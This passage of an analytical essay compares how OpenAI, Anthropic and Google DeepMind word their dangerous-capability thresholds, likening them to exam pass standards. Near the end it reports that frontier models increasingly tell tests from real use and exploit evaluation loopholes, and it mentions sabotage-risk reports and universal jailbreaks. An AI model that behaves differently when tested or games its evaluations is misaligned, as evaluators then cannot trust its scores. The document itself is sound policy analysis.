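Neither company says who the user is. OpenAI may have left this out deliberately, because a model that automates an operation from start to finish needs little from the person who launches it. Google DeepMind's threshold, however, is about uplift, which depends on who the user is. For example, a tool that greatly expands what a beginner can do may only save a professional an hour.

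The word "sufficient" adds nothing to Google DeepMind's threshold, because uplift counts as sufficient if it leads to severe harm. The evaluator still has to decide how much uplift that takes. The opening of the Canadian medical definition was circular in the same way.

OpenAI's threshold is more informative because it names activities. An evaluator can at least try to find out whether a model completes an attack on a test network without help. But the activities are examples of a broader condition, the removal of existing bottlenecks, and the word "including" leaves room for others. Like a range descriptor, the threshold does not identify the least that a model needs to enter the level. OpenAI does not say whether automating attacks on one poorly maintained network in five would be enough, or what makes a target "reasonably" hardened. The Critical threshold drops the word "reasonably", among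 other changes.

The word "existing" is also a problem because what exists changes over time. OpenAI's biological threshold has a baseline of 2021, but its cyber threshold has no date. If one company's model removes a bottleneck in the spring, that bottleneck no longer exists in the autumn, so a second company's equally capable model could be read as not meeting the threshold. OpenAI presumably does not intend that reading, and adding a year would prevent it.

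### Anthropic's revision of May 2026

Thresholds for new kinds of weapon concern stronger teams and much greater harm. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for these weapons in May 2026, which lets readers compare its two descriptions of the same danger. The earlier one is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's Critical threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which a model can meet in either of two ways.

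| Part | Anthropic, before the revision | Anthropic, after the revision | OpenAI, Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | "Threat actors", for example *moderately* resourced teams with expert backing | A *well*-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Route 1: an expert. Route 2: nobody |
| Task | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Design and deploy a novel weapon from start to finish | Route 1: develop a *highly* dangerous novel threat. Route 2: complete the making of a regulated or novel biological threat |
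| Amount of help | "*Significantly* help" | Replaces one of a *small* number (for example, hundreds) of *world-leading* specialists | Route 1: "enable". Route 2: the model does everything |
| Baseline | Empty | For example, only the best AI models of 2023 | Empty |
| Conditions | Empty | Empty | Route 1: empty. Route 2: connected to tools and equipment, with no human intervention |
| Harm | Damage "*far beyond*" catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Comparable, for example, to a new agent in the US disease-control agency's class A |
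| Closest exam text | Policy definition | Threshold descriptor | Route 1: policy definition. Route 2: threshold descriptor |

Anthropic's old threshold included a user, a task and a harm, but little that would help someone decide a close case. A model meets the new one if it can functionally substitute for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier. In practice, this means a team with the model could do what would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist. This is a much better basis for judgment than the old wording, "significantly help", because an evaluator can ask specialists what they would contribute to such a project and whether the model contributes it too.

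Most of the detail is in four footnotes. One uses COVID-19 as the comparison for harm. Another describes the kind of team Anthropic has in mind, one that real threat actors could plausibly assemble. The footnote on the baseline prevents evaluators from arguing that a model adds little because its immediate predecessor was nearly as good. The fourth defines "a small number" of specialists as "hundreds", which makes the threshold somewhat less demanding than it would be if only five people in the world had the necessary expertise, because a model would then have to match some of the rarest skill there is.

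Three of these four footnotes, on the team, the baseline and the number of specialists, are worded as examples, so they define the threshold less strictly than they seem to. An evaluator who used the AI models of 2025 as the baseline would depart from Anthropic's example without contradicting the threshold. Deleting "for example" from all three footnotes would make the threshold considerably firmer.

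The new text also does not specify how reliably the model has to replace the specialist. Exam panels attach a probability, such as 0.67, to the word "can". Anthropic asks whether a team "could" accomplish the work, which might mean the team would probably succeed, or only that success is possible. For a weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19, a one in twenty chance might be enough to justify strong safeguards, but the evaluators would need to know that this was the standard.

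Anthropic says it made the revision to better track "the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to companies' documents, Anthropic considers the revision a clarification, not a substantive change. The old and new texts don't entirely support that description, because they would classify some models differently.

A model that could replace the missing specialist on a weapon as harmful as COVID-19, but no worse, would meet the new threshold but not the old one, which required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A model that saves an expert-backed team half its time on a far more destructive weapon, but cannot replace anyone, arguably gives significant help and so meets the old threshold, but it does not meet the new one. The richer team in the new text probably also lowers the threshold, since a team with more money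 and skill needs less help from the model. The revision therefore lowered the threshold in some respects and raised it in others, and its net effect depends on the model.

Developers should still revise thresholds that evaluators cannot apply, but they should keep the old versions available, as with exam descriptors. Anthropic does this well, keeping earlier versions of its policy on its website and publishing a marked-up comparison with most revisions. It could also test a few imaginary models against both versions to show readers the practical effect of the changes.

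Under OpenAI's second route, a model meets the threshold if, when connected to equipment, it can do the whole job without human intervention. This test doesn't require judging how much a person benefits from the model. It is clear but probably too demanding to use alone. A model that needed a technician to step in twice would not meet it, and OpenAI would then have to rely on the much vaguer first route.

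### Words without fixed tests

The wording of a threshold may matter little if evaluations determine what it means in practice. Anthropic's policy was closer to this before October 2024, when it relied on evaluations specified in advance. Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold. It reasoned that predefined tests could miss new risks or be more cautious than the threshold requires. Its best tests also changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

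These are good reasons to avoid building a test into a policy, but a developer that gives up fixed tests depends more heavily on its wording, just as an examining body does when it replaces its exam paper. Anthropic recognises part of this difficulty when it says that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would ultimately prefer third parties to judge developers' arguments. Google DeepMind says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

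At least some thresholds can be worded more precisely. Under Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for instance, a model qualifies as a substitute for the company's researchers only if its costs are within a factor of five. Biological thresholds are harder to write because nobody can run the full experiment, but developers could still specify a year, a kind of user or an amount of time.

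### Comparisons across companies and outside standards

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including the three discussed here and Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. It uses versions from before the 2026 revisions. It lists capability thresholds among the elements the policies share, but the thresholds are not interchangeable because they use different tasks and baselines, as shown above. Two companies could test equally capable models and correctly report that one model had crossed its developer's threshold and the other had not.

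Regulation gives developers a reason to make their wording more uniform. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from the Preparedness Framework, uses "systemic" for both catastrophic risks under California's frontier AI law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, asks developers to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

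"Measurable" can have a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, a capability is measurable if evaluations that track its potential for severe harm exist or could be built. OpenAI already requires this of the capabilities it tracks most closely. A school test is measurable in this sense if it produces scores, even if nobody has decided what score a proficient student needs. In the stronger sense, a tier is measurable only if evaluators can tell from the results whether a model has reached it. Most of the thresholds in the tables above meet the weaker requirement at best.

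The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published AI Capability Indicators (2025) that are much closer to exam descriptors. They describe five levels of performance in each of nine areas, such as language, problem solving and vision, with the highest level corresponding to full human ability. They resemble range descriptors, and they show readers who know nothing about benchmarks roughly how far AI has come. But the OECD designed the levels to compare AI with people, and a developer could not simply choose one as the threshold for stronger safeguards. Two models at the same level in language and problem solving could differ in whether they help a novice make a weapon if only one has learned the relevant biology.

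## Disputes over models near a threshold

An unclear threshold does little harm while every model is far below it. But since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each had models close enough to a threshold for its exact wording to matter. Anthropic strengthened the safeguards for one model without deciding whether the model needed the stronger ones. Between February and July 2026, it also made three changes to the wording of its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI announced that a model might have reached the company's highest level for cybersecurity, and two weeks later it announced that the model had.

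### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the company required a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for any model that reached its lower threshold for weapons of mass destruction. A model reached this threshold if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. The threshold came from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). Version 2.2 (2025), which had taken effect earlier in the month of the release, changed only a footnote.

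An appendix explained how to judge "significantly". Evaluators would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. They would assume the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. The corresponding threshold in Anthropic's current policy includes neither the baseline nor the time limit.

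The appendix defined the task more loosely. It counted help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying a weapon, whereas the main text required users to get a weapon *and* deploy it. Anthropic also kept a confidential list of specific capabilities that would lead it to apply stronger safeguards. In an exam, that list would be the threshold descriptor, and the published paragraph would be the policy definition.

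The policy required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had passed it. In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected a substantial period in which it could neither show that models were close to the threshold nor rule out the risk.

"Cannot rule out" is a decision rule that an evaluator can follow without believing that the model is dangerous. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model under weak safeguards would be 19 times as bad as putting strong safeguards on a harmless one. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the expected harms of the two mistakes are equal when 19*p* = 1 − *p*, or *p* = 0.05. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold should therefore apply the strong safeguards, and can still truthfully say that it probably has not.

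Anthropic applied ASL-3 protection to Claude Opus 4 while announcing that it had not yet determined whether the model needed it. It had concluded that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the protection, but had warned that models in the near future might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes coming models as facing "an increasing risk of meeting this threshold". Acting early also gave the company time to test and refine the safeguards before it was sure it needed them.

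The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for help with weapons. They also included more than 100 security controls, one of which limits the rate at which data can leave the company's systems. A model's files are so large that, under this limit, a thief would need a long time to copy them. Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

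A reader commenting on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused by the distinction between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that the company was treating as if it had, and wondered whether it meant that Anthropic had technically kept an earlier commitment. The distinction made no difference to the safeguards in place on the day of release. It can matter for promises that depend on a model's official level, because the company then has to know whether the model has actually reached that level. For example, Anthropic had once committed to defining the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models of the level below, though it dropped that commitment in version 2.1.

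Anthropic also changed what it would have to do once a model reached the threshold. That May, it amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to withstand. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around the safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. That argument is reasonable, but the change made the security requirement easier to meet just before the company applied the safeguards, and someone comparing only the threshold's wording would not have noticed.

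### When ruling out became difficult

The same policy had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. This threshold was unusually close to an exam description because it compared the model with a person whose work the evaluators knew well. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to apply ASL-3 security and write a case that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing their own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

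On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report served much of the same purpose as the written case, so a wrong classification would matter less in practice.

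The Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 decisions show the strength of a precautionary rule and its main weakness. A company can apply safeguards before an argument about wording is settled. But "rule out" also needs a standard, and the only one in version 2.1 is that the company itself is satisfied. As models improve, evaluators can rule out fewer of them, and a rule like this eventually puts every new model in the same category and no longer helps anyone decide which models need more than the usual safeguards.

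Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It removed AI R&D-4, created a separate threshold for sabotage risk, and kept one threshold for automated research.

### Four wordings of dramatic acceleration

The surviving threshold comes from AI R&D-5, the higher of the two in version 2.1, which was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. To quantify this, Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power used to train the best models grew 4.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms and improvements after training added further yearly factors of 2.8 and 3. Together these give about 35-fold growth a year in effective compute, the amount of computation that would have produced the same improvement without better methods. Two years' progress in one year would be 35², or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

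| Version | What has to double | Compared with | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model, observed or projected | The 2018–2024 average | None in the numerical test |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "AI progress" | 2018–2024 | A model "could" produce the doubling |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Progress in aggregate AI capabilities, observed or expected | The rate expected without significant help from AI | Plausibly a substantial cause |
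| 3.4, July 2026 | The same | That rate, and also the fastest sustained rate seen before AI helped significantly | Plausibly a substantial cause, with further acceleration likely |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes its rewrite to a collective action problem, in which the world may not be safer if one careful developer pauses and others don't. This explains why Anthropic changed its commitments, but not why it changed this definition. The new definition, which Anthropic called a working version, covered a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

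Readers saw that this sentence could refer to a model that doubles the rate at which AI improves or to one that doubles the productivity of AI researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the first reading in version 3.1 and noted that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

An example in that version's footnotes shows how much the readings differ. Computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so total progress is ninefold. Doubling the rate of total progress means 81-fold progress in a year. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' work at the old rate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally. The speed of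 discovery then grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that speed takes nine times as much labour.

On the other reading, researchers only have to become twice as productive. In the same model, algorithms then improve 1.41 times as fast and total progress is about 1.2 times as fast. An AI model could therefore meet the productivity reading while falling far short of the one Anthropic chose. The company's update page describes the rewording as a clarification that does not significantly change the policy's substance, presumably because Anthropic had always meant the reading it chose. For anyone who had assumed the productivity reading, however, the rewording raised the threshold considerably.

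Version 3.1 also added a second way to meet the threshold, through models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost. That route at least describes a model capability.

The July revision settled how to classify progress that is not speeding up. Suppose progress on some index averaged 8 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and 10 points a year in its fastest sustained stretch. Chips then become scarce, and progress would fall to 6 points a year without AI tools, but with them it is 12. Version 3.1 counts this as dramatic acceleration, if its other conditions hold, because progress is twice what it would be without the tools. Version 3.4 does not, because progress is only a fifth faster than in the fastest earlier stretch.

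Anthropic said the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. If other factors slow progress as fast as AI speeds it up, the trend might just continue. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". For the same reason, it strengthened the last condition. In April, the condition required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration, but since July it has required that this seem likely.

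The revision fits the stated purpose but excludes a situation that deserves attention. In the example, half of all progress depends on AI tools. If chips became plentiful again, progress could jump well past the threshold even if the models stayed the same.

### What the disputed phrases do

"Observe or expect" lets Anthropic declare the threshold met based on what it expects from models still in training, rather than waiting most of a year to observe a yearly rate. But the wording doesn't specify how far ahead the company may look or how confident it has to be. It also sets no minimum duration for the faster rate, though the baseline rate must have lasted for at least three generations of models. A single release that brought several months' gains forward could briefly make current progress look twice as fast.

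The baseline of past progress is on record, though people can disagree about when AI's contribution became significant. The other baseline, the rate that would have occurred without AI, has to be estimated because no leading developer still does research without it.

"Substantially attributable" is meant to exclude acceleration from other causes. If a surge in spending on chips raised progress from 8 points a year to 20 with no help from AI, the numerical test in version 2.1 would count it, but the later versions would not. The condition is easy to satisfy once the doubling is established, because it only has to be plausible that AI research tools were a substantial cause. An evaluator who thought there was a one in three chance of this could reasonably call it plausible. "Substantially" could also mean anything from a third of the acceleration to nearly all of it.

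All these phrases describe a rate of progress, which is not a property of any particular model. The same model might double the rate of progress at a company with plenty of computing power for experiments but not at one with very little. Testing a new model on its own therefore cannot show an evaluator whether it has crossed the threshold. If the threshold could not also be crossed by replacing researchers, there would be no minimally dangerous model to describe.

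### Anthropic's models between July and November 2026

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered its models as of July 15. The company found that the pace of progress had not yet doubled, but SiliconANGLE quotes it as saying "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated, meaning that models scored so highly that further gains no longer showed. An exam board would have the same trouble if every borderline candidate got full marks.

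The Next Web summarises the finding as research being significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. But the threshold concerns AI progress, and as the calculation above shows, research productivity can much more than double before progress doubles. Readers still easily confuse research productivity with progress, even though Anthropic revised the text to separate them.

The report also discussed an internal model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it appears to be more powerful than Anthropic's top model, Mythos, and the company did not plan to release it. Withholding a model keeps the public from misusing it but does not in itself stop the company from using it to speed up research, so whether a model is public hardly matters for this threshold.

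METR had already criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The review questioned the use of survey answers, citing METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated responses to such surveys. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. The second criticism is a good reason to keep a test based on acceleration, despite the problems with its wording.

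Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it doubts Anthropic's conclusion about what METR calls the company's "early warning threshold", and thinks it plausible that these models had already crossed it.

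On the same day, METR published a second document, about Anthropic's progress up to October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its estimate as roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. The threshold is a factor of 2, almost exactly in the middle of the range, so Anthropic's progress could be well short of it or well past it.

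Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential information could accelerate other developers, which is a real concern when the subject is how to make AI progress faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely. It also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have produced agreement.

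The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She pointed to an internal Anthropic capabilities index on which progress was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. She also relied on METR's conclusion that AI automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued.

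Cotra and METR's review did not necessarily contradict each other, because the review concerned the models of July and Cotra was judging the situation in the autumn. Her reading is natural, but it is more definite than the estimate supports. Whether the factor is above or below 2 could depend on which earlier period is the baseline. If AI was already helping significantly in the year before October 2025, that year is too fast a baseline and the true acceleration is greater. If some earlier run of three model generations was faster, the acceleration is smaller. What the index measures also matters, because Anthropic's footnote defines doubling with an example about effective compute, and twice as many points on an index is equivalent only if the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

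Cotra checks the result against what it implies about researchers' labour. She estimates that AI would at first have to multiply their labour by about 4 to 9 to double the pace of overall progress. Maintaining that pace takes more labour as easy discoveries run out, so she puts the current figure at perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, which is close to her figure, but METR's warning about surveys applies to these self-reports too.

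By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Cotra reports that the version of its registration statement filed that week warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Expecting to observe a doubling within weeks would already have satisfied the threshold's first condition, so the warning is consistent with a threshold not yet met only if Anthropic considered a doubling possible but did not expect it. Such cautious wording is unsurprising in a prospectus, a legal document that warns investors about risks, but it is hard to reconcile with a threshold that depends on what the company expects.

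### OpenAI's Critical threshold

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to use tools to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is to devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

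Between its two announcements about Astra in the late summer of 2026, OpenAI became surer of its evidence, but the definition stayed the same. It was sensible to announce the possibility while the evidence was still uncertain, because customers and security teams could start preparing before the company finished its evaluations.

The published evidence fits some parts of the threshold's wording better than others. InfoQ reported that Astra produced exploits against a browser and an operating system kernel, which shows that it could break into hardened software. Readers may disagree about whether two targets count as "many" and whether a browser is a "critical system". Experts also led the testing, so it is unclear how much the model did alone. These gaps would be serious for a weaker model.

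On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results that bear more directly on the second route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both models compromised a simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted weakness, and both models did original security research to get in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded, so the test can distinguish between strong models.

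The institute took the results as support for the Critical rating of both models. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The safeguards were also off, which is appropriate for testing what a model can do. OpenAI's definition does not cover defenders or starting access, so a critic could say that the test was too easy, and OpenAI could reply that the definition does not require a harder one. This omission would matter more for a model that succeeded in one run out of five.

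### Meaning, evidence and consequences

One way to sort these disagreements is to imagine that everyone had the same complete data. If they would still classify the model differently, they disagree about what the threshold means. If they would agree, their dispute was about evidence. People who agree on both can still disagree about what the developer should do next.

Whether the February wording of Anthropic's research threshold referred to progress or productivity was purely a question of meaning, and so is the choice between the baselines of versions 3.1 and 3.4. The August risk report contains another example, about a different threshold. According to The Next Web, Anthropic found that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift with novel weapons but did not meet the threshold it had rewritten in May. The same models might have met the old threshold, which used the words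 "significantly help".

Whether Opus 4 could help an attacker was mainly a question of evidence. Anthropic could in principle have answered it with more study, although it acknowledged that the comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice. OpenAI's two weeks of further testing also resolved a doubt about evidence. The dispute over Anthropic's rate of progress is partly about evidence and partly about meaning. More data could narrow the range of 1.3 to 3, but METR and Anthropic would still need to agree on the baseline and on how to interpret an index of capabilities.

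The least discussed disagreements are about consequences. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise. If Anthropic had accepted METR's view that a crossing was plausible, it would have struggled to rule one out, and stronger safeguards would have followed. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met "if we determine" that its conditions hold. The same evidence can therefore oblige Anthropic to act under one version but not the other, even if everyone reads the definition of acceleration the same way.

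Crossing the current "dramatic acceleration" threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop development. If the company concludes that a model has crossed it and redacts important parts of the public risk report, it must obtain a full external review. It must also delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. METR can therefore consistently find a crossing plausible and the risk low. Someone who thinks the threshold should trigger a pause is objecting to the policy itself, and more evidence about acceleration would not resolve that objection.

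## Where the comparison between candidate and model holds and fails

The minimally competent candidate is useful because examiners have met people who would only just pass and can picture one. A minimally dangerous model would help AI evaluators in the same way only if it resembled that candidate in the respects that matter. Nobody seems to have published an argument that it does, so anyone who wants to borrow the method has to check its assumptions.

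### One line or several routes

A licensing exam usually requires candidates to have several skills at once. A doctor who takes excellent histories but injures patients while examining them is not competent. A model, however, needs only one way to cause harm to be dangerous. If it can break into hospital networks, it is dangerous even if it is useless for fraud.

This difference has a consequence that is easiest to see with numbers. A model's profile is its level in each relevant ability. One profile is weaker than another if it is lower in at least one ability and higher in none. A profile is minimally dangerous if it is dangerous and no weaker profile is. (This assumes that extra ability never makes a model safer, which is reasonable as long as safeguards are left out.)

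Suppose two abilities matter, A and B, each on a scale from 0 to 4, and there are two routes to harm. A model is dangerous if

(A ≥ 3 and B ≥ 1) or (A ≥ 1 and B ≥ 3)

The profile (3, 1) is minimally dangerous because it opens the first route, and lowering either number closes that route without opening the other. The same is true of (1, 3) and the second route, and there are no other minimal profiles. Their average, (2, 2), opens neither route. Now suppose that a competent candidate needs at least 2 in both A and B. Then the only minimally competent profile is (2, 2), since every other candidate who passes is at least as good at both.

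| Profile (A, B) | Total | Dangerous? | Competent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | Yes, minimally | No |
| (1, 3) | 4 | Yes, minimally | No |
| (2, 2) | 4 | No | Yes, minimally |

A standard-setting panel could easily describe the wrong model if its members pictured different minimally dangerous ones. If half pictured (3, 1) and half pictured (1, 3), averaging their judgments would give (2, 2), which is harmless. Taking the higher figure for each ability would give (3, 3), and a developer who waited for that profile would miss both minimally dangerous models. Taking the lower figures would give (1, 1), which is not dangerous either, though it could serve as a quick screen because a model with a 0 in either ability needs no further testing. A total score doesn't solve the problem, because a cut score of 4 would classify the harmless (2, 2) as dangerous and a cut score of 5 would classify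 both minimally dangerous models as safe.

Many exams are less strict than this example. As Perie pointed out, most tests let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. If the pass mark is a total of 4, all three profiles in the table are borderline passes, yet one description is enough because the average of two candidates who each total 4 also totals 4. Averaging also works when candidates must meet every requirement, because the average of two passing candidates passes. (Mathematicians call a set with this property convex.) Two separate routes to harm break this property, so the exam method can handle one route at a time, and each route needs its own description.

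Some developers already define thresholds that a model can reach in more than one way. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) collected several companies' cyber thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. A model reaches Microsoft's critical level if it gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or if it enables a well-resourced expert to carry out novel strategies against hardened targets. OpenAI's High and Critical levels also each have two alternative criteria. A model reaches Amazon's threshold only if it enables a moderately skilled person both to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and to automate their exploitation, so a model that could only discover them might not qualify.

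Two attacks suggest why separate descriptions matter. Jackson and colleagues recount that in early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. That November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Unlike the criminal, the group presumably had plenty of expertise and wanted speed and scale. A description of the weakest model that could have met the criminal's needs would therefore reveal little about the weakest one that could have met the group's.

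A finding of safety is therefore harder to support than a finding of danger. To show that a model is below the threshold, a developer has to show that it falls short on every route, and good evidence about one route may reveal nothing about the next. The list of routes is also unlikely to be complete. Jackson and colleagues think that companies focus too much on novel, spectacular attacks and may overlook how AI changes ordinary ones. They recommend breaking thresholds into parts that evaluators can monitor together and link to several scenarios, which is close to writing one description per route.

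### Acquaintance with the borderline

The physicians on a Canadian panel teach and supervise new doctors every year, including some who only just pass, but very few people have studied a model close to a capability threshold. Models also improve so quickly that one release can be clearly below a threshold and the next clearly above it. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human engineer five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had the same success rate on tasks that take about 12 hours.

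Studying a borderline model at length may not settle what it is like. When METR assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, it had access to evidence that most outsiders will never see, but both its researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about what the evidence showed.

Earlier models can make up for some of this lack of experience. Sadler wanted written standards to come with exemplars, and models on either side of a threshold could serve as these. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are one such pair, because Sol never broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network and Astra did so in every completed run. Evaluators can also run an old model on a new test as often as they like, change its tools, and count how often it succeeds, whereas an exam candidate who sat the same paper a hundred times would remember it.

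The gap between those two models is wide, and the minimally dangerous model could be anywhere inside it. A developer could narrow the gap by testing copies of a model saved at successive points in training, or by giving the stronger model fewer attempts. Examiners, by contrast, cannot produce a candidate halfway between two others.

Old models cannot always be run, however. In January, METR (2026) revised its estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the software through which a model uses tools. METR also skipped models that had been far from the frontier on release, though that would not prevent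 their use as exemplars. A developer that wants to base its thresholds on past models therefore has to preserve those models and let outside evaluators run them.

Someone also has to decide which side of the line each exemplar is on. The exemplars closest to the line are the most informative and the hardest to classify. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it had not determined whether the model needed them. Such a model is a poor exemplar of either side until someone with the authority to do so officially classifies it. In the meantime, evaluators could still use it to learn what kind of evidence the company considers inconclusive.

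### What the description describes

An exam candidate works alone for a fixed time with whatever the rules allow, whereas the danger from a model depends on who uses it, with which tools and behind which safeguards. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for monitoring AI risk, defines the risk as the harm expected over a given period. This risk can change with computing resources or deployment conditions, so it is not a property of the model alone. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that even a model's capabilities depend on context, prompting and the tools connected to it.

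The same model could be harmless in one setting and well past the threshold in another, so the minimally dangerous model can only be defined for a particular setting. Jackson and colleagues find that thresholds often don't specify the setting, and warn that a company may underestimate the risk if its tests don't account for expert users.

A threshold has a serious gap if it doesn't specify who will use the model, with what tools and for how long. Exam drafters routinely fill a similar gap when they decide whether a new doctor or lawyer will work under supervision. A threshold can likewise describe the weakest model that would enable a computer science graduate to complete a particular attack in three months with a given set of tools.

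The description should leave out safeguards, because it is used to decide which safeguards a model needs. If it included them, a developer could argue that a model needed no protection because it was already protected. Leaving them out is also realistic for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that users can weaken such a model's safety protections by training it further.

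Exam candidates nearly always want to pass, so an examiner can assume that they are trying. A model's low score may mean that it lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the testers chose poor prompts or tools, or that the model recognised the test and behaved differently. The open-weight framework reports that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. One clean success is therefore enough to show that a model can do something, while repeated failures show only that these testers did not get it to do so with the equipment they used.

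A description can partly allow for this by stating how hard testers must try. Anthropic's early policy gave figures. Evaluators could, for example, use 1% of a model's computation to draw out its abilities and keep a sixfold buffer below the threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that specific methods may become outdated and that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer. The new requirement is closer to the actual threat, since attackers will not stop at 1%, but it is much harder for outsiders to check.

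The effect of tools on a model's performance also complicates the use of exemplars. If evaluators place a model below a line and someone later gets it across with better tools, the original label applied only to the model with its old tools. An exemplar should therefore come with a record of how the testers ran it.

### A baseline that moves

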